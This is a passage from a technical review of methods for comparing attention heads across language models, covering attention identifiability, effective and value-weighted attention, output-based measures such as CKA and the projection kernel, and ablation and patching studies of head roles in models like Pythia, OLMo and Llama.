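| Head Mass | 95.0 | 91.8 | 73.3 |
| Proportional, from repeating the text | 94.8 | 91.9 | 73.1 |
| Proportional, from reading the text | 61.1 | 53.0 | 37.7 |

The last two rows use the same formula and differ only in whether the attention comes from repeating the document or from reading it the first time. Using attention from the first reading is worse than having no fixed budget.

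Instability can't explain the failure. When Maiorca and colleagues applied the Head Mass recipe to the first reading, the shares from one document correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 with those from the other 199, depending on the model. But the correlation between first-reading shares and repetition shares averaged only 0.28 over five models. So a head's share can be a stable property of the model and still be the wrong quantity for deciding how much memory the head needs.

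Kim and colleagues found that a model spreads its attention over many more entries while first reading a text than while repeating it, and that the reading pattern doesn't match the entries the model uses later to answer questions. Lin, Geng and Bourgeat (2026) compared how the reading and repeating passes rank the entries within each head in *EchoPress*. The typical rank correlation was 0.21 in Qwen3-8B and 0.24 in Llama 3.1 8B. It rose to 0.68 and 0.74 when they recalculated the reading pass as if each position could see its whole section of the text and came after the end of the document. Much of the difference therefore comes from where a position is relative to the text it attends to.

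The comparison of 67 models used only the first reading, so it doesn't show whether the models also need the same tokens later. In a smaller, related experiment, Maiorca and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct read and repeat each document, then used a fitted linear map of its attention to guide which entries five larger models kept. Three of the five came from other model families. With Head Mass budgets, this guidance improved 13 of 15 RULER results at the shorter text length. On LongBench, a set of more varied long-text tasks, it improved only one of eight results and made six worse.

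## What attention weights leave out: two constructed counterexamples

The scores discussed so far mostly measure whether two heads attend to the same tokens, which is separate from whether they pass on the same information. Two small examples show that heads can match in one respect and differ in the other.

### Same attention, unrelated content

Suppose two heads process three-word sentences such as "The cats slept", in which the second word is "cat", "cats", "dog" or "dogs". At the last position, both heads always put all their weight on the second word. Head 1 copies a value that depends on whether this word is singular or plural, while head 2 copies a value that depends on which animal it names. Both heads have a value of 0 for the other words.

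| Second word | Attention of both heads | Output of head 1 | Output of head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| cats | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| dog | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| dogs | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The heads have identical attention, so their similarity is 1 on any measure of attention. But if the four words are equally common, the output of one head gives no information about the output of the other, and no baseline would reveal this.

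### Different attention, same output

Now suppose the three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. A head with the attention (0, 1, 0) outputs 2, and so does a head with the attention (0.5, 0, 0.5), because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The cosine between their attention vectors is 0, but the later layers receive the same number. Softmax gives every unmasked token a weight above zero, but (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) also both output 2, and their cosine is 0.04.

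Any two of these vectors differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Adding such a multiple leaves the output unchanged because 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0, and it leaves the sum of the weights unchanged because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, count such directions for real heads. A position that attends to *n* tokens has *n* weights. If the value vectors have *d* entries, keeping the output fixed imposes at most *d* conditions, and keeping the sum at one imposes another. At least

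n − d − 1

independent directions of change remain. This is 1 in the example. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 directions. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, which is therefore not the case for long texts.

For texts of no more than *d* tokens, there is generally no such freedom. With causal masking, *n* is the number of tokens that a position can see, so early positions in a long text have no freedom either. In the stability tests of Bali and colleagues, which used prompts of 15 to 80 tokens, a head of width 64 would have at most 15 such directions at any position. The same head would have nearly 2,000 in the 2,048-token texts of Maiorca and colleagues.

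Even when the output determines the weights, very different weights can produce nearly the same output. If the three values are (1, 0), (2, 0.01) and (3, 0), the count gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 free directions. But the weights (0, 1, 0) produce (2, 0.01) and the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) produce (2, 0), a difference that might have little effect on later layers.

### Can a real head produce the alternatives?

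One objection is that attention weights can't be negative. Brunner and colleagues show that this limits how much the weights can change but doesn't generally prevent them from changing. For example, if the weights are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), one can add at most 0.3 × (1, −2, 1), which gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), or subtract at most 0.2 × (1, −2, 1), which gives (0, 1, 0).

However, the attention vectors that produce the same output can all be very similar. With the same values, the attention (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) outputs 1.03, and the only alternatives lie between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015), all with cosines above 0.99 with each other. The first token has the lowest value, so no mixture of the other two can match it. Having many free directions therefore doesn't guarantee that very different attention vectors can produce the same output. When a head concentrates on a token with a distinctive value,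 the alternatives may all be close to the original.

Attention sinks could make it easier for heads with completely different attention weights to produce the same output. If the values are 0 for the sink and 1 and −1 for two other tokens, then the weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) both give an output of 0, because the first head attends only to the sink and the second head's contributions cancel.

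A further objection is that a head can't produce every set of weights, because it computes them from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the rank of a head's table of attention scores therefore can't exceed the length of a key, which was 64 in their model. The rank is the largest number of rows in which none is a linear combination of the others. They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, built 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each with Brunner and colleagues' method, and worked out which scores would produce them. Every alternative required scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

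This shows a gap in the original argument, but it doesn't show that attention is unique. Randomly built alternatives would almost never meet the rank limit, even if many others did. Counting free numbers suggests that many do. When keys and values both have length *d*, a table of scores with rank *d* has 2nd − d² free numbers. Of these, *d* only add a constant to each row, which softmax ignores, and fixing the head's output at every position uses up another *nd*. That leaves

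2nd − d² − d − nd = d(n − d − 1)

For 128 tokens and *d* = 64, this is 4,032, half of the 8,064 directions that the whole matrix would have without the rank limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues still describe attention weights as prone to being non-unique. They postulate, but do not prove, that shorter keys make the weights more identifiable.

A much stronger restriction is that a head uses the same query and key matrices for every text. In BERT-base, these two matrices together have 98,304 entries per head. Requiring the same output on one text of 128 tokens imposes 128 × 64 = 8,192 conditions, so with more than 12 such texts the conditions outnumber the entries. If the value and output matrices stay fixed, a head is therefore unlikely to have different attention and the same output across a large test set. Heads in separately trained models also differ in their value matrices, so we can't use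 this argument to estimate how often their attention could differ while their outputs agree.

### Removing the part that cancels

Several methods are meant to bring a comparison closer to the heads' outputs. The table shows how they score the two examples. CKA needs outputs that vary, so for the last column we can add a second text in which all three values are twice as large.

| What one compares | Same attention, unrelated content | Different attention, same output |
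|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (cosine) | 1 | 0 |
| Effective attention (cosine) | 1 | 1 |
| Value-weighted attention (cosine) | 1 | 0 |
| Head outputs (CKA) | 0 | 1 |

Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which removes the part of an attention vector that has no effect on the output. With the values 1, 2 and 3, both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). The two heads are now correctly identified as equivalent, but their weights no longer sum to one, and in other cases some weights can be negative. Effective attention also can't distinguish the heads that read "cat" and "dog", because it removes nothing from their attention.

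In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) object that such weights are hard to use as explanations. They instead remove only changes that preserve the sum as well as the output, and call the result efficient attention. Both heads in the example then become (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which still outputs 2. Naim and Asher also present a proof that efficient attention is never negative, but a hand calculation contradicts it. For the attention (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), removing these changes means subtracting 0.162 times (1, −2, 1), which gives about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

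In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found that the correlation between effective and ordinary attention was exactly 1 for texts under 64 tokens and fell as texts got longer. The middle-layer peak in attention to separators disappeared when they measured effective attention instead of ordinary attention.

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* reports a similar change on five language tasks. One of them, MRPC, involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The share of its attention matrices with vertical stripes, which mostly come from separators, fell from 47 to 17 per cent. This drop is surprising because effective attention should equal ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and texts in MRPC's development set average 58 tokens, according to Brunner and colleagues. The drop may have occurred because the calculation included padding, the filler tokens that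 bring short inputs up to a fixed length, since padding would create freedom that the text itself doesn't have.

### Weighting attention by what the head writes

Value-weighted attention, which Maiorca and colleagues sum to get marginal attention, combines each token's attention weight with the length of the vector that the head writes from it. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* reports that these two factors often offset each other in BERT. Their rank correlation was −0.69 among separators but only −0.06 among ordinary tokens. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but their attention weights showed no such trend (0.06). BERT therefore seems to play down common words mainly through its value vectors, which a comparison of attention weights would miss.

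The weighting also helped match German words to their English counterparts in a translation model. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the highest attention weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8 per cent. Choosing the one with the highest value-weighted attention reduced this to 25.0 per cent.

The main benefit of value weighting for comparisons between models is that sinks count for less. The vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0) from the worked example have a cosine of 0.988. If both heads write vectors of length 0.05 from the first token and 1 from the others, the cosine of their value-weighted attention is 0.17.

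However, value-weighted attention gets both constructed examples wrong. It uses the length of each value but ignores its direction. The values 1 and −1 have the same length, so the heads that read "cat" and "dog" still look identical. The two heads that both output 2 become (0, 2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1.5), which still have no overlap.

Effective attention has the opposite weakness. It removes weight that cancels exactly, but a token with a very short value vector can keep its full weight if that vector is linearly independent of the others. This may be why BERT's opening marker contributes little under value-weighted attention but remains important under effective attention.

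### Comparing the outputs

A more direct approach is to compare the heads' outputs. CKA takes a table for each head, with one row per token in the test texts and one column per entry of the head's output. This comparison gives the right answer for both examples and works for heads of different widths.

*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method on a 12-layer BERT. It multiplies each head's output table by its own transpose. For a text of 128 tokens, this gives a 128 by 128 matrix in which a high entry means the head's outputs at two positions point in similar directions, are large, or both.

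Nearly all heads in the last layer attended similarly, mostly to full stops and commas, but their output matrices differed. One head linked repeated words across the whole text, such as two occurrences of "airport", while the others mostly linked tokens closer together. This resembles the example with identical attention and unrelated content, though here the attention was only similar.

Halevi and colleagues don't compare models, but their matrices could be compared across models because both axes are tokens. If one first subtracts the average from each column of the output tables, the cosine of two such matrices is exactly linear CKA. The two methods therefore use the same information, but CKA reduces the comparison to one number, while the matrices show which tokens a head gives similar outputs.

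The result of either method depends on where one measures the output. Halevi and colleagues use the 64 numbers per token that come before the output matrix. Doubling one of these numbers and halving the matching column of the output matrix leaves the model's predictions unchanged but can change the similarities. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 0, which becomes 3 if one doubles the first entry of each. Measuring after the output matrix avoids this problem.

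Output comparisons still need a baseline. For pure noise, CKA is roughly p / (p + n), where p is the head width and n is the number of tokens. Two unrelated heads of width 64 would therefore have a CKA of about 0.33 on a single text of 128 tokens, but less than 0.01 on 10,000 tokens. Two heads that both attend to the current token may also look alike just because they receive the same word.

The outputs also don't show where the information came from. In "The cat saw the other cat", one head may attend to the first "cat" and another to the second, and both may write nearly the same output. Checking whether two models take information from the same place therefore requires comparing their attention as well as their outputs.

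### Comparing weights without test texts

Head outputs depend on the chosen texts, but one can also compare what heads are able to read and write. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 entries and a head's output matrix has 64 columns, so everything the head writes lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. The query, key and value matrices each define a subspace that the head reads from.

The Projection Kernel measures how much two of these subspaces overlap. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, apply it to heads within one model. One describes each subspace by 64 perpendicular vectors of length one, puts them in the columns of tables U and U′, and computes

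PK = ‖UᵀU′‖²

The result is 64 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones, and 10 for subspaces that share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular. For random subspaces, the expected value is 64² / 768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the baseline can be calculated without running a model. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using this baseline for significance tests, because values in real models vary more than the formula predicts, even for the types of weight matrices that seem least related.

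To test the measure, they used labels from research on how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They compared matrices of the same type, such as two query matrices. On average, a pair of heads with the same label overlapped more than another pair 81 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 79 per cent for four other ways of comparing weights. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the figure was 78 per cent, against 80 per cent for the best alternative.

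A high overlap doesn't guarantee similar attention. Suppose one head has the query (1, 0) and two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives the scores 1 and 0. A second head that swaps the two entries of every query gives the scores 0 and 1. Both heads read from the same subspaces but attend more to different tokens.

The Projection Kernel also can't compare separately trained models directly, because their residual streams may be rotated relative to each other. Randomly rotating GPT-2's residual stream and adjusting its matrices to match would lower each head's overlap with its original version from 64 to about 5.3.

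The models would first need a shared basis. A rotation like the one McCann fitted between copies of Pythia-70m could provide it, but fitting one requires test texts, and the models' residual streams must have the same width.

If two models share a tokeniser, one might also compare their heads through the vocabulary. Yamagiwa and colleagues measure how strongly each token's output vector, which the model uses to score that token as the next one, falls within a head's subspace. This gives each head a list with one number per token, so one could compare the lists even if the models had different widths. They don't test this comparison. They found that many of the top tokens for one late head in GPT-2 small concern politics, but that the lists for early heads were hard to interpret.

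### Learning the same task with different attention

Separately trained models can also solve the same task with different attention because the rest of each model adapts to its attention. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) study this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using sequences of nested brackets in which "[()]" is valid and "[(])" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model must know which opening bracket is the most recent one still open. A head that attends to that bracket would be an obvious solution.

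Their main theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type of each bracket and its depth, which is the number of brackets open at that point. Let s(x, y) be the second layer's attention score from bracket *x* to bracket *y*. Under some technical conditions, a model can predict optimally for sequences of every length only if

s(x, opening) − s(x, closing)

is the same for every closing bracket *x*, where "opening" and "closing" are a matching pair. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It allows the contributions of a matching pair to cancel, as they must, because a closed pair has no effect on what can come next. If a pair left a remainder, inserting that pair many times would drown out the information about which bracket was still open.

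Many kinds of attention satisfy this condition, including attention spread evenly over all earlier tokens. Suppose the model has read a start marker followed by "[()". Each of the four tokens gets a weight of ¼. If the value vector of ")" is the negative of that of "(", the two cancel, and only the start marker and "[" remain. The feed-forward block can then detect that "[" is still open. Value-weighted attention would be misleading here because it would rate "(" and ")" as contributors even though together they add nothing.

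Wen and colleagues also trained small two-layer models with one head per layer, from 40 random starts for each design. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy on sequences like those in training. To compare the second-layer attention of two models, they added up the squared differences between their attention matrices on the sequence "]](((())))". This sum averaged 2.20 for models with position information, 2.27 for models without it, and 2.85 for random attention matrices.

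These figures are weaker evidence of different attention than they seem. Random matrices mostly spread attention widely, which keeps squared differences small. Two heads that each attended to a single token at each position, and to different tokens at every position after the first, would differ by about 30. A difference of 2.20 could therefore mean that two concentrated heads largely agree, or that two widely spread heads have little in common. The plotted attention varies visibly between models, but comparing the trained heads on different sequences would give a baseline for judging how unusual these differences are.

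When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. The theorem allows many solutions in this case too, but training with a given design produced nearly the same one each time. Knowing that many solutions exist is therefore not enough to predict how much trained models will differ.

The models had also learned less similar solutions than their accuracy suggests. They did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. Training that encouraged balanced attention improved these results. Some of the variation may therefore come from models learning different approximations that work only on short sequences.

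Wen and colleagues extend the warning to comparisons of weights. They prove that a sufficiently large random transformer can approximate any transformer once some of its weights are set to zero. The same random transformer can yield two versions that behave differently but share any one weight matrix chosen in advance, so comparing only that matrix would give a perfect match. The proof shows only that such pairs exist, and ordinary training may rarely produce them.

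## Similar attention tested against causal role

Comparing two heads' outputs shows whether they pass on the same information, but later layers may not use it. To find out whether a head matters, one has to change its output and see whether the model's predictions change.

### Removing a head or replacing its output

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts. Suppose a head outputs 5.1 after a singular subject and 4.9 after a plural one. Zero ablation removes the baseline of about 5 that later layers always receive, which could disrupt the model's behavior for reasons unrelated to grammar. Mean ablation replaces the output with 5.0, which removes only the difference between singular and plural.

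Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on another. The model runs once on a clean prompt, once on a corrupted prompt that lacks the crucial information, and once more on either prompt with one head's output taken from the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that putting a corrupted output into the clean run tests whether the head is necessary, while putting a clean output into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

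Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, use the second direction to study verb endings. The clean prompt might have the subject "he", which requires "speaks", and the corrupted prompt "I", which requires "speak". If D is the model's score for the clean prompt's verb form minus its score for the other form, then

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

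For example, if D is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after patching, the head has restored half the difference.

Removing a useful head may have little effect, because other heads may take over. A large effect doesn't prove that the head has a special role, since removing any heads from some layers does great damage. The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

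### One attention pattern in three models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tests whether heads with a given attention pattern have the same causal role in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The first two are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 8 of a layer's 64 feed-forward blocks. Every word in the prompts is a single token in all three models, so Xu did not need to merge tokens.

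One task uses sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, which ends with "John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The research on GPT-2 small had found name-mover heads, which attend from the last position to the correct name, and S-Inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name and make it less likely. Xu ranked each model's heads by how closely their attention followed each pattern and used mean ablation to remove the top five. Xu also removed the heads with strong previous-token attention and the induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

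The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The brackets give the mean and standard deviation for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-Inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
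| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Accuracy before removal | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |

The name-mover row is the clearest case of similar attention with different causal roles. Pythia's sharpest name-mover head puts about 20 times as much attention on the correct name as on the repeated one, while no head in OLMo or OLMoE reaches 8 times as much. Yet removing Pythia's top five name-movers slightly improved its accuracy, while removing OLMoE's top five lowered its accuracy by 18 points. Xu suggests that in Pythia the answer is already in the residual stream by the time these heads attend to the name.

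Pythia's name-movers do contribute to the task, though. Removing them together with the S-Inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, far more than the separate effects of +7 and −33 would suggest. The average score difference between the correct and the repeated name fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model now scored the wrong name higher on average. Each group apparently compensates for the loss of the other, which removing one group at a time would not reveal.

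The S-Inhibition row partly supports matching heads by attention. In Pythia and OLMo, which have different developers and training data, removing heads with this pattern caused drops of 33 and 32 points, much larger than those from removing the random sets. Xu emphasises that these heads are the most important group in OLMo but only the second most important in Pythia. The near-identical effects seem more relevant than the ranking to whether similar attention goes with a similar role.

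Xu measures how specific an effect is by dividing it by the average effect of removing random sets of heads. This ratio is 34 for OLMoE's name-movers and 7.4 for Pythia's S-Inhibition heads, but the first is large mainly because the random average is close to zero. The two effects are 3.4 and 3.9 standard deviations from the average of the random sets. The effect for OLMo's name-movers is less than one standard deviation away, so there is little evidence that they matter more than their neighbours.

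Accuracy can also hide a head's role. Removing OLMoE's S-Inhibition heads barely changed its accuracy, but the score difference between the correct and repeated names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. The intact model already scored the correct name above the repeated one on 99.6 per cent of prompts, and its errors came from ranking some other word first. The 26-point accuracy gain from removing its previous-token heads therefore can't come from choosing better between the two names.

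### Three more tasks

Xu repeated the experiment with three other tasks:

- Greater-than: continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Xu selected heads that attend from the last token to "32".
- Successor: continue a sequence such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday. Xu selected heads that attend to the current token.
- Variable binding: read where two people live, then complete "Alice lives in" with the right city. Xu selected heads that attend to that city.

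| Top five heads for | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | −69 (random 0) | −1 (random 0) | −5 (random 0) |
| Successor | −38 (random −21) | −81 (random −58) | −2 (random −21) |
| Variable binding | +37 (random −8) | −27 (random +6) | −9 (random −6) |

Pythia's performance on the greater-than task depends almost entirely on the heads selected by their attention pattern. In OLMo, removing the heads selected in the same way lowered accuracy by only one point, although it did reduce the model's preference for valid numbers.

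The successor results are hard to interpret because all five selected heads in OLMo and two of the five in OLMoE are in the first layer, where removing any five heads can be disastrous. The selection also went wrong in Pythia, where the top-ranked head gives 91 per cent of its attention to the previous token and 7 per cent to the current one. It scored well because the ranking divides attention to the current token by the average for tokens other than these two, which share the remaining 2 per cent.

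Attention sinks explain why removing the top five heads for variable binding in Pythia raised accuracy from 49 to 86 per cent. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token. When Xu excluded such heads and chose a new top five, removing the new heads lowered accuracy by 16 points. In OLMo, all five selected heads attend mainly to the first token, but removing three of them one at a time lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points. When Xu excluded sink heads in OLMo, removing the new top five had almost no effect. A head with a large sink can therefore still affect accuracy, which is a reason to rescale the rest of its attention instead of dropping the head from a comparison.

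Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model depend most on the same kind of head to a comparable extent. The results for variable binding contradict this. Removing previous-token heads had the largest effect in both OLMo and OLMoE. Accuracy fell from 79 to 47 per cent in OLMo and from 91 to 53 per cent in OLMoE, a relative loss of about 41 per cent in each.

Previous-token heads also had the largest effect in OLMoE on greater-than and successor. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models generally rely on previous-token attention for such tasks, but calls this a starting hypothesis because it comes from one model. The comparison favours previous-token heads, because Xu removed eight of them but only five task-specific heads. On greater-than, the effects were close, at 6.0 points for previous-token heads and 4.6 for task-specific heads. The table of ten random draws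 covers the task-specific heads but not the previous-token ones.

### How much do random controls vary?

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper, shows why ten draws are better than one. Xu removed induction heads from the same three models using zero ablation. Each of the 2,000 test sequences has 256 tokens, with a random pair A B early in the sequence and A again at the end, where the model should predict B. Xu selected heads whose attention to B was at least 50 times what B would receive if attention were spread evenly.

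| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

This is good evidence that one attention pattern can identify heads with the same role in separately developed models. Three or four heads accounted for nearly all the ability in each case. However, the accuracies are low, and OLMo's fell from only 20 correct answers to 1. In OLMoE, removing random heads reduced accuracy almost three quarters as much as removing the induction heads. Xu also tested OLMoE on ordinary web text, at positions where the next token had appeared earlier. There, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

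Each random result in the table comes from a single draw. To check how much draws vary, Xu used a looser threshold, which selects 11 heads in Pythia. Removing the original random set for this threshold had raised Pythia's accuracy from 4.05 to 36.05 per cent. Eight further draws gave a mean of 8.02 per cent and ranged from 0.65 to 28.30. Xu could not find out why removing some random sets raises accuracy so much. If the draw at 0.65 had been the only one, random heads would have seemed nearly as important as induction heads.

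Removing previous-token heads also destroyed induction, reducing accuracy to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.3 per cent in OLMoE. The standard explanation is that previous-token heads record at each position which token came before it, and induction heads use this record to find the right position to attend to. Removing either of two heads with quite different attention and functions can therefore have the same effect if one depends on the other.

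The differences between the three models may also not come from their designs. Xu has only one trained copy of each. In the same paper, six copies of a 51-million-parameter model learned the same retrieval task with different sets of heads.

### Heads that resemble brain responses

Attention patterns can recur across many models without being important for the task. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues found an example in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (2026), which compares attention heads with human brain activity. People saw seven icons arranged in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth (here, B) while electrodes recorded activity at the front of the head. The researchers gave 17 language models the same patterns made of words or symbols.

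The eight patterns form 28 pairs. For each attention head, Pinier and colleagues measured how much its output differed between the two patterns in each pair, then correlated these 28 differences with those in the brain signals. In Llama 3.1 70B, they sorted the 20 heads with the highest correlations by which symbols the heads attended to. Nine "novelty" heads mostly attended to the symbol that occurs only once, and seven "repetition" heads mostly attended to repeated symbols.

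Sorting the top 20 heads of each model separately produced a novelty-like group in all 17 models and a repetition-like group in 13. This is less impressive because about 47 per cent of all heads in these models matched the novelty profile, compared with 44 per cent of the most brain-like ones. Fifteen of the 17 models also belong to the Llama or Qwen families, and some are fine-tuned versions of others in the set.

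To test whether the heads matter, Pinier and colleagues removed them in order of score and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. They also ranked heads by causal effect, which they estimated by patching outputs from intact prompts into scrambled ones. Removing the top 12.5 per cent of this ranking lowered performance by 42.6 points more than random removal did. For heads ranked by similarity to the brain, the largest extra loss was 12.8 points, after removing 24.5 per cent of the heads. For repetition heads, the largest extra loss was 11.2 points.

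Removing novelty heads never lowered accuracy by more than 0.3 points beyond what random removal did, and it usually did less damage. Removing 800 of Llama 3.1 70B's 5,120 heads in this order lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50 per cent. In seven of eight other tasks, removing novelty heads was also less damaging than the typical random removal.

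These random sets matched the number of heads but not their layers. If novelty heads are rare in the layers where removing any head does severe damage, they would seem less important than random heads for that reason alone. Pinier and colleagues mention the need for layer-matched controls. They also found that heads with large causal effects attended to the same unrepeated symbol in several patterns, so where a head attends was not enough to distinguish these heads from the others.

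### Narrow test texts

In five of the eight patterns, the only unrepeated symbol is also the correct answer. In those five, a head that detects the unrepeated symbol would therefore attend to the same place as a head that detects the answer.

Xu's greater-than prompts create a similar ambiguity. In "from the year 1732 to the year 17", the token "32" belongs to the starting year. It also follows the earlier "17", which is where an induction head attends, and it is four tokens before the end. The table shows where three made-up heads with different rules would attend from the last token:

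| End of the prompt | Induction head | Head that finds the starting year | Head that looks four tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1732 to the year 17 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1732 to the year 18 | no match | 32 | 32 |
| 1732 to roughly the year 17 | 32 | 32 | to |

On Xu's prompts, all three heads would have identical attention at the last position. Because every prompt has the same layout, they would agree just as well when compared across different prompts. The shuffled-document baseline would therefore show that the match could come from the layout alone. But only altered prompts, such as those in the second and third rows, would show which rule each head follows.

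The ambiguity seems to have affected which heads were selected. Six of the ten induction heads that Xu found in the three models are also among the top five heads for greater-than, including all three in OLMo. One of these, head 8 in OLMo's layer 12, is also in the top five for name-moving and for variable binding. It may have several functions, or one function that fits all four descriptions.

For this reason, Luger and colleagues view heads over a wide range of text. They had previously described one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. But when they looked at examples of general text where the head was most active, none was a multiple-choice question. They now think it copies whatever the model has marked as relevant, such as the correct option or information about who speaks next in a dialogue.

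Another head in that model seemed to follow a clear rule on specially written sentences. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, although one is in a different country. 98 per cent of the time, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The rule was much harder to recognise on general text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". If another model stored this information at a different token, two heads with the same rule would have different attention patterns.

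Averaging similarity over general text can hide rare differences between heads. If two heads attend identically at 99 per cent of positions and have no overlap at the rest, their average similarity is 0.99, even if the remaining 1 per cent includes every multiple-choice question. Reporting similarity separately for each kind of text would help.

The underlying computation may stay the same even when labels change with the test inputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, some heads' role labels changed when the inputs were redrawn. The study also tests this possibility for circuits, the sets of connections between components that a task depends on. It extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from an earlier occurrence of a sequence, using rarer or more common words as inputs.

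The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare words also helped on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The circuits differed partly because a model has redundant connections and the extraction method keeps only some of them. The different rankings that Xu found across models might also overstate how differently the models work, though this study compared circuits only within each model.

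### Comparing similarities within each model

One can also compare models without pairing their heads, by measuring the same similarities within each model and checking whether the results agree. Gidi and colleagues did this with six models from five families. For each language, they patched every head in turn and scored it by how much it helped restore the right verb form. They then correlated the heads' scores between languages within each model.

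Suppose Spanish and Italian verbs depend mostly on head 1 of a small model, while Chinese sentences depend on head 3. In a larger model, Spanish and Italian might depend on head 20 and Chinese on head 7. In both models, Spanish is closer to Italian than to Chinese in the heads it depends on. This comparison doesn't require knowing whether head 1 corresponds to head 20, and the models can have different sizes and tokenisers.

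Among 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. In every model family, these languages resembled each other more than they resembled Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs don't change in this way. In all six models, English was closer to the 24 languages when its verb had an "-s", as in "he speaks", than when the verb had no ending.

Part of the contrast could come from noise. In Chinese, the correct verb is the same for both subjects, so there may be little for patching to restore. Small, noisy effects would correlate poorly even if the heads had the same roles. The same problem could affect English verbs without an ending.

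Gidi and colleagues also checked whether important heads attend similarly in different languages. For each head among the 20 most important in both languages of a pair, they compared how it divided its attention between the subject pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else on prompts in the two languages. The average similarity was 0.93. Each head was compared only with itself, so the result doesn't show that separate heads with similar attention have the same role.

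Cosine similarity can also be high simply because attention is grouped into only three broad categories. In languages whose verbs change form, important heads gave about 0.29 of their attention to the pronoun and 0.69 to "everything else", compared with 0.18 and 0.76 in the other languages. Gidi and colleagues describe this as a stark contrast, but the cosine similarity of the two average profiles is 0.98.

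A fuller comparison of two models would correlate their tables of language similarities, which have up to 276 entries for 24 languages. It would also need a baseline, since Spanish and Italian prompts share words and grammar that could make any model process them alike. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't identify a head's counterpart, because two models could group the languages the same way and still use different mechanisms for verb endings.
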